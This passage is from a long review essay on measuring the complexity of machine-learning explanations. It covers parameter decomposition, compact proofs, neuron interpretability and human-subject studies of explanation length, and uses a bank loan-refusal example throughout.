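| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The count of 205 belongs to the fourth row, so an explanation with 205 pieces per token accounts for a model about as good as this one was after 12% of its training. The adversarial results also show a weakness. The KL divergence between the new and original outputs, where 0 would mean no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps.

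Some resistance to the adversary is essential, because otherwise a useless decomposition could get a perfect score. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate piece for every training example, designed to give the right output for that example alone. Each input then needs only one piece and the reconstruction is exact, but the pieces are just a lookup table, like the dictionary with an entry for every text. They also show that demanding complete resistance could rule out good explanations, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from parts that hardly matter. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

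The researchers compared VPD with *transcoders*, which imitate a network's layers using a few active features. One transcoder feature can affect several layers, while one VPD piece belongs to a single matrix, so they counted in three ways: active units per module, active units needed to reproduce a layer's output, and total active parameters. VPD had the lower prediction error at a given size on all three. But VPD had been trained to reproduce the model's final output, and the transcoders only to reproduce each layer. When both methods were trained on matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it held up better when the test differed from the training.

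VPD shortens the description of the weights a network uses on each input. But Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation those weights carry out, and they concede that the first is only a proxy for the second. Two decompositions could both use 205 pieces even if the pieces interacted simply in one and in a very complicated way in the other. Each piece also contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 pieces contain roughly 315,000 to 787,000 numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the field still lacks a principled measure of how simple the computation in one piece is.

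### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

*Compact proofs* avoid the need to choose a unit. The method is to use an explanation of a network's internals to prove a guarantee about the network's performance, then judge the explanation by how long the proof takes to check and how close the guarantee comes to the true performance.

Suppose we want to prove that the bank's network follows the rule "at least three of five". We can do this without understanding the network by running it on all 32 kinds of applicant. With thirty conditions, the same method would take over a billion runs.

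Now suppose we believe the network has one unit per condition, adds up their outputs, and approves anyone whose total is above 2.5. We examine the five units separately and prove that each adds between 0.9 and 1.1 if its condition holds, and between 0 and 0.05 if it doesn't. Anyone who meets three conditions then gets at least 2.7, and anyone who meets two gets at most 2.35. So the network must be right in all 32 cases, and we can prove this without running any of them. With thirty conditions, we would need to examine only thirty units.

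The guarantee gets weaker when we understand the units less precisely. If we can prove only that a unit adds between 0.8 and 1.2 when its condition holds, someone who meets three conditions might get only 2.4, and someone who meets two might get 2.55. We can still be sure about applicants who meet none, one, four or all five conditions, but they make up only 12 of the 32 kinds. The guarantee therefore drops to 37.5%, even if the network never makes a mistake. We could bring it back to 100% by running the network on the other 20 kinds, but that would make the proof longer.

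An explanation therefore gets credit for simplicity only if it saves work in the proof. A lookup table would save none, and a circuit that left out an important backup would make the proof fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation. But large networks contain many small, irregular effects. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is very weak.

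### Back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers thought single neurons were hopeless as units of explanation. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, the company behind VPD, argued that they were wrong. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of the examples, a neuron in an image model that fires for the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also fires for cats' faces but not for a dobermann's.

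In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives estimates for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". Around 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

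According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come. The rise from 1.7% to 90% also comes partly from a change in what counts as success, and the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable.

If neurons turn out to be good units, counting becomes simpler because there is no dictionary to learn or send and no reconstruction error. We also measure L0 in the network instead of choosing it, so we can't set it to the wrong value. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer, so an active neuron would take about 12.6 bits for its index and 8 for its strength, slightly less than a feature from a dictionary of 16,384. Counting poles instead of neurons would add one bit. But neurons in models like this are almost never exactly zero, so we would need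 a threshold for "active", and the count would depend on it.

Some of the complexity would also move from the number of units into their labels. "Pointed shapes" is short, but a label that correctly predicted every object the neuron responds to might be much longer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. A looser definition lowers the number of meanings we count.

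A neuron with a clear label is not always the most compact unit of description. The image model InceptionV1 has a well-known set of curve-detecting neurons, and Fel and colleagues found that they all respond to positions on one continuous loop of curve orientations. We could describe the same state with several curve neurons or with one block and a position on the loop.

Nanda also worries that we may understand only part of what a neuron does, because it could have a further role when it fires together with another neuron. Twenty active neurons form 190 pairs, so an explanation with 20 labels might be missing up to 190 more, one for each pair.

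## How complexity affects what people understand and prefer

Every measure so far counts something in an explanation or a network. Researchers have used two methods to study whether a higher count makes an explanation harder for people to use. They either give people a task that requires using an explanation and record time and errors, or ask people which explanations they prefer. The results of the two methods often differ. In the experiments on AI explanations below, which date from 2013 to 2024, people read rules, tables of coefficients, charts or one-sentence explanations, so the findings are weak evidence about the long prose explanations that current language models write.

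### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked people to check recommendations made for aliens. They chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. Each participant saw a few facts about an alien, a set of if-then rules that supposedly described the machine's reasoning, and a recommended meal or drug. They then had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, so they could vary one kind of complexity at a time:

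- **Length.** The set had 2, 6 or 10 lines, with two or five terms in the "then" part of each rule.
- **New concepts.** The set contained one to five cognitive chunks. For example, "windy" might mean that the alien was coughing or checking the news. Some sets defined the name and then used it, while others spelled out the conditions each time.
- **Repeated terms.** The facts that applied to the alien appeared between one and five times in the rules.

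They recruited 600 people online and kept 452 for the analysis, mostly by dropping those who failed the practice questions.

A year later, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) and its conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, reported a larger experiment that recruited 900 people and included 367 in the analysis. It added two tasks. In one, participants worked out a recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

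The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the time taken to answer correctly, as estimated by straight-line fits. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions. "Full range" means from the smallest number tested to the largest.

| Added to the rules | Narayanan: each one | Narayanan: full range | Lage: each one | Lage: full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3.3–3.8 | 26–30 | 1.0–1.2 | 8–9 |
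| Term in each "then" part | 1.3–1.7 | 4–5 | 1.6–2.4 | 5–7 |
| New concept | 4.6–8.4 | 18–34 | 5.9–6.0 | 24 |
| Repetition of the relevant facts | 2.1–2.4 | 9–10 | 0.9–1.9 | 3–6 |

A new concept cost more time than a new line in both experiments, and repetition cost little. Lage and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of repetition at all. They conclude that people who design explanations should worry about new concepts first, then length, then repetition. (Their text and their table of results seem to have the food and medicine versions the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the order.)

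The order of these effects is more reliable than their sizes. In the second experiment, a new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines, but in the first it added only as much as one or two. Over the full range tested in the first experiment, adding lines added about as much time as adding concepts. So we can't use these experiments to decide how to weight lines and concepts in a single complexity score. A named concept also needs a line to define it, so some of the time attributed to the concept is due to the extra line.

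The result on repetition matters because methods that build rule sets often penalize overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues treat avoiding overlap as equivalent to avoiding repeated terms, and suggest that researchers have put too much effort into it. But removing overlap can increase repetition. When we rewrote the bank's ten rules so that they never overlapped, the total rose from 30 conditions to 45, so each of the five distinct conditions appeared nine times instead of six. Lage and colleagues varied repetition in their experiments but didn't test overlap separately.

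People took longer to answer when the rules defined a name for a concept instead of spelling out the conditions. The difference was 12 to 15 seconds in the first experiment and 8 to 13 seconds in the second. Both teams had expected names to make people faster. The delay may be because a reader has to find two short lines, the definition and the rule that uses it, instead of one long line.

The names also had little chance to be useful. In the second experiment, each one appeared only about twice in a set of rules. If a concept joins two conditions and is used twice, spelling it out takes four conditions, while naming it takes two conditions and three mentions of the name (one to define it and two to use it). Each question was also about a different alien, so nobody could learn the vocabulary. An applicant who reads "weak record" in a single refusal letter has a similar problem, unlike a clerk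 who uses the term all day. Lage and colleagues suggest testing familiar concepts, and they cite a 2016 experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found that no kind of complexity significantly affected whether people answered correctly. In the earlier experiment, only two of the ten effects on accuracy look clearly significant, both in the medicine version. More lines made people less accurate, while more new concepts made them more accurate, perhaps because the concepts forced them to concentrate.

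Complex explanations may still cause errors when people are in a hurry. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no strict deadline, so people could make up for a difficult explanation by taking longer. They expect that a time limit would turn the delays into errors. They also excluded 59% of the people they recruited, mainly for failing practice questions, so the results may not apply to applicants who find the bank's letter confusing.

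The task affected people's speed and accuracy about as much as the explanation did. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changing a fact than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. This is a problem for the bank, because "would I have got the loan with less debt?" is this kind of question. An applicant who is given the whole rule can work out the answer, but a letter that lists the changes provides it directly.

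### Two features or eight

The alien experiments varied rules, but many explanations of credit decisions are lists of weighted features. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a linear model that predicts New York apartment prices. Participants saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the coefficients, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. The groups therefore differed only in how much of the model they saw. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

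In the first experiment, 1,250 participants studied ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for twelve more. People who saw the model's two coefficients guessed much more accurately than the other groups. Judging from the test statistics, their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations lower. A second experiment with cheaper apartments gave a similar result.

People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's predictions, behind even those who saw no coefficients. They also estimated the real prices least accurately. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments. Although the eight coefficients explain the model completely and faithfully, showing them seems to have left people less able to predict it than showing the outputs alone. This is some of the best evidence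 we have that a higher count can make an explanation worse for its reader.

However, being able to predict the model didn't make people use it better. Those who saw the two coefficients followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates. They rated their confidence in the model slightly higher, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment didn't find this difference. A third experiment measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the model's, and found no significant difference either.

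Seeing the coefficients could also make the model's mistakes harder to notice. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two surplus bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't, even when there were only two coefficients.

The numbers probably distracted people from the odd layout, and people who could work out the model's prediction probably anchored on it. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the coefficients did no measurable harm. The harm also essentially disappeared in a fourth experiment, which added a message pointing out unusual apartments. A short, faithful explanation can thus help someone predict a model's output without helping them notice when the model is wrong.

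### When a fuller explanation helps

The evidence from apartment prices suggests that shorter explanations are better, but *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) found the opposite with a music recommender. The recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. The study varied two properties of the recommender's explanations: *soundness*, which is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and *completeness*, which is how much of the system the explanation describes.

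To reduce soundness, the researchers explained a simpler surrogate instead of the 100 trees. They used a single tree for medium soundness and a tree with one feature for the lowest. To reduce completeness, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out a chart of the whole process. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. The researchers then scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

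Participants who got the most sound and most complete explanations had three of the top four scores. Most people who got medium explanations scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected those explanations to work best. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it didn't, while everyone else averaged 4.3 and 6.3.

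Sound but incomplete explanations worked badly. The highly sound explanations showed several complicated trees, and participants who saw them expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. Those who saw the trees without an explanation of the whole process had some of the worst scores. So a faithful explanation of one component can be harder to understand when people aren't told how it fits into the whole process.

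The experiment had only 17 participants, in groups of four or five, so one unusually attentive person could change a group's result. Also, no group got an explanation low in both soundness and completeness, which would be the closest match to the one-sentence explanations that commercial recommenders gave at the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the fullest explanation would beat the simplest one.

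The apartment and music results may not conflict. Eight coefficients add more numbers to a calculation, while a chart of the whole process shows how the parts of a system fit together. The studies also measured success differently, since apartment participants had to predict a price and music participants had to describe a system. The music participants spent up to two hours on the study, and a researcher kept asking them for reasons. An applicant who glances at a refusal letter is more like a participant in the apartment study.

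Other evidence on size is just as mixed. Lage and colleagues cite two studies, one by Allahyari and Lavesson and one by Elomaa, in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. But *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered less accurately and less confidently when given larger tables, trees or sets of rules.

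### Is seven the limit?

Researchers who want a fixed cap on the size of explanations often cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Nelson Cowan later estimated that the number is about four when people can't group or rehearse the items. I don't think we should use either number as a limit for a refusal letter, even though it would be convenient.

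The first difficulty is deciding what counts as an item. Lage and colleagues repeat the well-known example of the string CIAFBINSA. Its nine letters are too many for most people to remember easily, but anyone who recognizes the CIA, the FBI and the NSA has to remember only three things. Memory capacity is therefore measured in chunks, and the number of chunks depends on the reader. A credit analyst might take in "failed three of five, including debt" as one familiar pattern, while an applicant has to think about each condition.

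People can also reread a letter, so they only need to remember the information they carry from one step to the next. To apply "at least three of five" or "at least six of eleven", a reader would only have to keep a running count. A formula with four awkward decimal weights has fewer parts but could be much harder to use without paper.

None of the experiments found a threshold at four or seven. In the alien experiments, people could answer questions about ten lines of rules, though they took longer. The researchers tested only three lengths and fitted a straight line, so they would probably have missed a sudden jump in difficulty. The apartment experiments tested only two and eight features. Two is below Cowan's four and eight is above Miller's seven, so the results are consistent with almost any limit or with no limit at all.

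Psychology offers somewhat better support for measuring the logical structure of a rule. According to Lage and colleagues, Feldman found in 2000 that people's difficulty in learning a concept tracked its *Boolean complexity*, roughly the length of the shortest formula that expresses it using "and", "or" and "not". This is a form of description length, and unlike most such measures it has been compared with human performance. But Feldman studied how people learn a concept, whereas an applicant reads a rule that someone else has already worked out. The bank's rule is also long when written with "and", "or" and "not", as it was in if-then rules, yet the English sentence is easy to read.

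### One cause or several

Research on everyday reasoning finds that people strongly prefer simple explanations, usually meaning those with fewer causes. Pacer and Lombrozo give the example of Chris, who is exhausted and losing weight. Chris might have chronic fatigue syndrome, a single cause that explains both symptoms, or two separate causes, insomnia and a poor appetite.

Experiments from 2007 measured how much more probable a complex explanation must be before people choose it over a simpler one. Participants diagnosed imaginary alien patients, and could attribute two symptoms to a single disease or to two separate ones. They generally didn't accept the two-disease explanation unless it was about four times as probable. For example, if disease A affects 1% of aliens and diseases B and C each independently affect 10%, having both B and C is as likely as having A. B and C would each have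 to affect 20% of aliens for the combination to be four times as likely. The preference for simplicity also tended to make participants who chose an improbable single disease remember it as more common than it was.

This bias may start from a reasonable assumption. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people might treat diseases as rare, in which case having one is generally more likely than having two. The assumption becomes a mistake when people keep relying on it after learning the actual rates. Neuroscience News reports that in later work by Vrantsidis, participants typically favoured one cause even when several might have been more accurate. Vrantsidis recommends thinking explicitly about causes that an explanation leaves out. An applicant whose letter mentioned only income might similarly assume that their debt was fine.

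It isn't obvious what counts as one cause. Pacer and Lombrozo found that people preferred explanations that left fewer causes unexplained. Two further experiments by Lombrozo also support the idea that people sometimes count only the unexplained causes. By this count, a bank that adds a sentence on why it cares about debt makes its letter longer but might make the explanation feel simpler.

Much of this evidence comes from a single kind of problem. *Inside Ockham's Razor* describes the usual design, in which one cause can produce several effects, or several causes can produce one effect each. A misplaced part might explain all of a faulty clock's problems, or worn gears and a winding fault might explain one each. A loan refusal is different because several conditions combine to produce a single effect.

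*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested whether this difference matters by having 544 adults compare a simple explanation with a complex one under one of three causal structures. The preference for simplicity was strongest in the usual design, where one cause or two explained two independent effects. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that were jointly sufficient for a single effect. Under the third structure, people favoured the complex explanation. The bank's guarantee of refusal is closest to the second case, since its three failed conditions are jointly sufficient for one refusal. We should therefore expect people to have a fairly weak preference for blaming the refusal on one condition.

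People can also prefer explanations that give several causes for a realistic event, as they did in experiments by Zemla and colleagues. The researchers think that people want to add causes until the outcome seems inevitable. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, a commentary on the experiments, suggests that people may instead have learned that such events usually have several causes. If so, they would be matching the explanation to what they know about the world rather than showing a general preference for complexity.

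Either reading suggests that a one-reason letter could seem less believable to someone who expects a bank to consider many things. Either reading also means we can't settle on a preferred number of causes without knowing what the explainee already believes about the decision.

### What people like in AI explanations

When researchers ask about AI explanations directly, people often prefer the longer ones, at least when all the options are fairly short. Liedeker and colleagues showed 280 people explanations of credit risk predictions that mentioned one, two or three features. There were three formats:

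- a plain statement of the reasons
- a counterfactual explanation
- a longer counterfactual that added an "even if" clause, describing a change that wouldn't affect the decision.

Fewer than 75% of participants found the one-feature explanations understandable, compared with over 80% for two or three features. Two features scored slightly better than three. The share who thought the explanation had enough detail rose with the number of features, from about 35% for one to about 50% for two and about 60% for three. The researchers conclude that medium complexity is a "sweet spot".

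The effect of adding features depended on the explanation's format. With more features, participants rated plain explanations as more understandable, counterfactuals as about the same, and counterfactuals with an "even if" clause as less understandable. The sweet spot also comes from a narrow range of complexity, since the most complex explanations in the experiment had only three features and an extra clause. Participants only gave ratings, so we don't know whether those who called an explanation understandable had understood it.

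Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people to choose between two explanations, one with three features and the other with six. Their first study asked 216 people about targeted advertisements and refused loans. The second asked 960 people about approved and refused loans for laptops and houses. The explanations also differed in format and in how specific their features were, and the researchers estimated the effect of each difference separately.

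The table converts their estimates into how often a person with average preferences would choose the longer explanation if nothing else differed.

| Decision | Would choose six features over three |
|---|---|
| Targeted advertisement | 66% |
| Loan refused (first study) | 72% |
| Laptop loan approved | 68% |
| Laptop loan refused | 52% |
| Mortgage approved | 67% |
| Mortgage refused | 64% |

People preferred explanations with six features in every case except the refused laptop loan, where the difference was too small to be significant. The researchers found no sign that this preference depended on how well people did on a test of careful reasoning. But people who did better on the test more strongly preferred specific features when the decision was about a loan.

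Three features counted as high complexity for Liedeker and colleagues but low complexity for Ramon and colleagues, so "medium complexity" means little unless we know the range. The two studies give no grounds for limiting a refusal letter to one reason. They also don't show that six reasons is best, because nobody saw more than six and participants in the second study were choosing for a fictional customer. Someone who had just been refused a mortgage might feel differently about a list of six reasons.

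### Preference is a poor substitute for performance

Ratings are easier to collect than measurements of task performance, and the two sometimes agree. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher difficulty ratings to the kinds of rules that took them longer to work through. Each new concept added about 0.2 points on a five-point difficulty scale, and each line about 0.05. But the researchers point out that online workers who finish faster earn more per hour, so the ratings may partly measure annoyance at losing money.

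In the music study, however, participants given complete but unsound explanations found them more worth the effort than other groups did. Yet they understood less than participants given sound and complete explanations. The group with complete but unsound explanations also gave the three lowest trust ratings, and some of them noticed that the explanations kept citing only loudness, which seemed implausible. Participants overall couldn't really tell soundness from completeness, since their average ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

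We should be most careful with ratings of trust or confidence. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of software that helps doctors make decisions. Overly detailed explanations made people trust the software more but also rely on it too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this but reduced trust. The detailed explanations that increased trust could therefore do more harm when the software is wrong.

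Suppose the bank tested two letters on its applicants, one with three reasons and one with six, and people preferred the longer one. Their preference wouldn't show whether the longer letter also helped them understand the decision better. To test that, the bank could ask each reader whether they would have got the loan with a higher income and lower debt, or with a longer credit history alone, and compare how many answered correctly with each letter.

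### Which measures have support from people

Counts of rules and features are the best-supported measures of complexity. More lines made people slower, and people predicted the output of a two-feature model much better than that of an eight-feature one. We can't turn these results into a standard penalty per line or feature, because the time each line added differed about threefold between two very similar experiments.

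Evidence also supports counting new concepts, but the count has to include the definitions that a reader must learn. Most measures of rule size treat familiar and new terms alike, although whether a term was new affected reading time more than an extra line did. The evidence for counting repeated terms is much weaker, and the evidence for counting unexplained causes supports it only as a guide to which explanations people prefer.

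The main human evidence for description length is Feldman's work on concept learning. The alien experiments give reason for caution about applying description length too directly. A good code saves bits by naming a repeated idea, but readers in those experiments were slower when the name was new to them.

None of these experiments tested entropy, the Gini index or the Hoyer measure, so they provide no evidence that a better score on any of these measures makes an attribution easier to use. The apartment experiments varied the number of features but not how evenly the weight was spread. A fairly easy test would be to show people attributions with four non-zero entries, some with equal weights and some with very uneven ones, and ask them to recall the reasons or name the most important one. If people did just as well with the equal weights, we would have evidence that entropy and Gini penalize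 evenness even though it doesn't make attributions harder to use.

Measures of a network's internals have less of this kind of evidence behind them. Researchers are the main users of these explanations, and the relevant test is whether a smaller circuit or a sparser set of features helps someone better predict what the network will do. The time Gao and colleagues took to work out three circuits is initial evidence, but they had no comparison group working on larger circuits.

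## Choosing the level of complexity for a particular person

In the experiments with people, the results changed with the task, the format and the reader, so no single length of explanation was best. To decide how complex an explanation should be, we have to start with a particular reader and what they are trying to do.

### From a decision to an explanation

The following procedure should work for most readers:

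1. Name what the explainee has to decide or do.
2. List the questions they must be able to answer in order to do it.
3. Cross off anything they already know.
4. Choose a measure that counts the parts they will have to read, check or act on.
5. From the valid candidates that answer the remaining questions, take the least complex.
6. Put the questions from step 2 to that person, or to people like them, and see whether they can answer.

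The first three steps resemble the questions that Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, suggest asking whenever someone claims that an AI system is explainable: who the audience is, what purpose the explanation serves, which inferences the audience has to draw, and what information they need to draw them. In the paper's example of a hospital tool that detects sepsis, clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was designed to support. They weren't interested in the cause of a patient's sepsis because it didn't affect the treatment, so even a very short account of the cause would have wasted their time.

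For the loan, the procedure gives three readers three different explanations.

| Explainee | What they have to do | Explanation | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who wants to reapply | Decide what to change | The two changes | Changes to make |
| Applicant who contests the refusal | Check whether the facts justify it | The three conditions that guarantee refusal | Facts to verify |
| Auditor | Work out the decision for any applicant | The whole rule | Length of the rule, plus any cases it leaves open |

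**The applicant who wants to reapply** could make any of six pairs of changes, so the bank has to find out which are realistic. Step 3 can also shorten the letter, because if the applicant has paid off enough debt since applying, they now meet two conditions and need only one more.

**The applicant who contests the refusal** can start with income, debt and credit history. If the bank's records on all three are correct, the refusal stands whatever the rest of the file contains, and the applicant can stop checking. But if one record is wrong, an explanation that lists only these three conditions is no longer enough. Suppose the bank has mixed up two people's credit files and is wrong about both credit history and missed payments. If the applicant corrects only the credit history, they meet two conditions, and the bank still refuses. To win, they would also have to know to check the missed payments.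 The letter should therefore mention that a fourth condition failed, or at least say how to get the full list.

**The auditor** needs the whole rule but may need much less for a narrower question. For example, the answer to "Does the model use the applicant's sex?" is yes or no, but it has to be correct for every applicant.

The scientist in Subhash and colleagues' example, who studies protein interactions, would choose a longer list than any applicant. Suppose 20 features matter to the model. One method lists 12 of them and nothing else. Another lists 40 features, of which 19 matter and 21 are false leads. The short list misses eight real features and the long one misses one. If each false lead takes the scientist a week to follow up, the long list is better whenever missing a real feature would set the work back more than three weeks. For an applicant, following a false lead could mean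 spending two years building up a credit history for nothing.

These readers therefore need explanations of different lengths that meet different minimum standards of faithfulness. For the scientist, we could require a list to include at least 90% of the features that matter, which rules out the shorter list. For the applicant, we should require every change on the list to make a difference.

### The explanation game

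Step 6 measures simplicity by what the reader can do with the explanation, which is how Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* (2020) defines it. In their game, Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output. Her helper, Bob, can run the model on any input. Alice tells Bob which other output she had in mind, which units she thinks in, which actions she is choosing between and how much she would gain or lose from each. Bob then builds a simpler model of the behaviour she cares about. She asks him what would happen if various things were different, and he answers from his model until she can predict the answers herself.

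They then score the explanation in three ways:

- **Accuracy** is how rarely Bob's model disagrees with the original model.
- **Simplicity** is how rarely Alice's predictions disagree with Bob's model.
- **Relevance** is the expected value, to Alice, of the best action open to her once she has the explanation.

This definition of simplicity depends on how well a particular person understands an explanation, not on how many parts it has. Watson and Floridi doubt that simplicity means anything apart from a particular mind, and say that an absolute measure would be of little use to Alice if she understood the "more complex" explanation better. For example, if Alice reads the bank's whole rule, which is perfectly accurate, but wrongly assumes that enough income is compulsory, she will mispredict the decision for the five kinds of applicant who lack enough income but meet at least three other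 conditions. Her error is 5 out of 32 kinds of applicant, or about 16%, however short the rule is.

Alice can set a minimum for each score. She and Bob can also use the full trade-off curve, which now has a third dimension, but an explanation on the curve can still be too inaccurate or too hard to use.

The third dimension is there because of cases like the following. A bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. It refuses Alice, a poor black woman, and tells her that the reason was her finances. This is true, but telling her that the reason was her race would be just as true and just as short. If the four combinations of race and wealth are equally common, the two explanations are also equally accurate, because each gives the wrong decision for one combination in four. Alice finds them equally simple.

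The two explanations have very different consequences, however. Watson and Floridi suppose that Alice is deciding whether to sue the bank. Suing is worth 5 to her if the reason was race and −1 if it was wealth, and not suing is worth 0. She starts out thinking the two reasons are equally likely, and either explanation makes her 90% confident in the reason it gives. If the bank cites her wealth, the expected value of suing is −0.4, so she gives up. If it admits that the reason was her race, the expected value is 4.4, so she sues. Watson and Floridi call the first case *counterfactual eclipse*, because an explanation that doesn't serve Alice's interests hides one that does.

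The example is a strong argument for including relevance, but the formula wrongly favors good news. Before Alice hears any explanation, suing has an expected value of 2 for her. If a different bank had refused her only because of her finances, an honest explanation would lower that value to 0. It would therefore score worse than no explanation, even though it would save her from a lawsuit she was going to lose. It would be better to measure how much the explanation improves her decision, given the bank's actual reasons.

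A simple explanation also does less harm here if it can give more than one reason. "We lend to anyone who is white or wealthy" has only two conditions, yet it is correct for every applicant, and neither condition can eclipse the other.

The most obvious objection Watson and Floridi discuss is that hardly anyone could supply everything the game requires of Alice, including a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and a value for every outcome. They reply that players can start with vague inputs and refine them, and that "Alice" may be a team of people with software. This is plausible for a regulator. An applicant with one letter and no Bob is much less able to supply these inputs, so the bank has to guess them.

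Simplicity and relevance depend on Alice, but once we have fixed her inputs, each of the three scores seems to be objective. This is a reply to the objection that any explanation can be called good if simplicity and relevance depend on her. However, the three scores still don't determine which explanation on the trade-off curve to choose.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions we should use models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining opaque ones. Watson and Floridi answer that no theorem guarantees that such a model will perform as well, and that companies would keep even a simple model secret. The first answer is weak because it relies on a result about every conceivable prediction problem, which has little bearing on lending. A better reply is that we still had to choose among four explanations of the bank's model, even though people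 can already understand that model directly.

(A fourth objection is that we don't demand this much of human decision-makers, who are bad at explaining themselves. Watson and Floridi see that as a reason to take advantage of models, since we can at least inspect them.)

Nyrup and Robinson would disagree with Watson and Floridi about who sets the purpose of an explanation. Watson and Floridi measure relevance by Alice's own preferences. For Nyrup and Robinson, whoever is discussing whether the system is explainable sets the purpose, and the audience's wants matter only if they are part of that discussion. If Alice only wanted to know whether to try another bank, an explanation chosen by her preferences might leave out the question of race. A regulator could still insist on an explanation that addressed it.

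### Which properties help with which task

Testing every explanation on every kind of reader would be very expensive. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow the options by first running the experiment on simulated people. Their motivating examples were a loan applicant, who may want only the most influential factors, and a compliance officer, who needs every detail to catch a small but illegal influence.

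The explanations were lists of feature weights in four versions: one as faithful as possible, one sparse (with some weights set to zero), one *robust* (the same for similar cases), and one both sparse and robust. The simulated people were small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. To imitate someone in a hurry, the researchers let some of these trees add up only the two largest weights in an explanation.

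The researchers then tested the most promising combinations with real people, whose task was to treat imaginary aliens. Each participant saw one version of the explanations, studied ten examples and answered 30 questions. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten in each group.

| Task | Best version in the simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
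| Say whether a forbidden feature affected the output | Faithful | Faithful was best |
| Say whether the output would rise or fall after a change | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful clearly beat only the sparse and robust version |
| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences |

The result for forbidden features is the most convincing. The model often gave the forbidden feature a weight of only about 0.05, and the sparse explanations tended to drop it. One participant noticed that the feature's weight was shown as 0 even in examples where the correct answer was that the model had used it. A compliance officer who asked for the top few reasons could miss an illegal one in the same way.

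The situation of the applicant who wants to reapply is closest to the second task. In that task, the most faithful explanations described small local ups and downs in the model and missed the overall trend, so they were a poor guide to larger changes. The one-word surrogate "refuse" is an extreme example, since it is useless to someone who plans to change two conditions. The experiment doesn't support the idea that such applicants need sparse explanations. In the simulation, making the robust explanations sparse as well made them less helpful. But the benefit of robustness may not have come from reading the explanations, because many people who saw the robust versions ignored them and worked out their own rules from the examples.

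Among all participants, the study confirmed 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted, and none was reversed. Among the better-performing half of each group, it confirmed 13. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose those people by their scores and then compared their scores, with only about five people left in a group. The paper's text also reports that sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure, but its results table shows no significant difference among all participants, so the effect presumably appeared only in the top half and has the same weaknesses.

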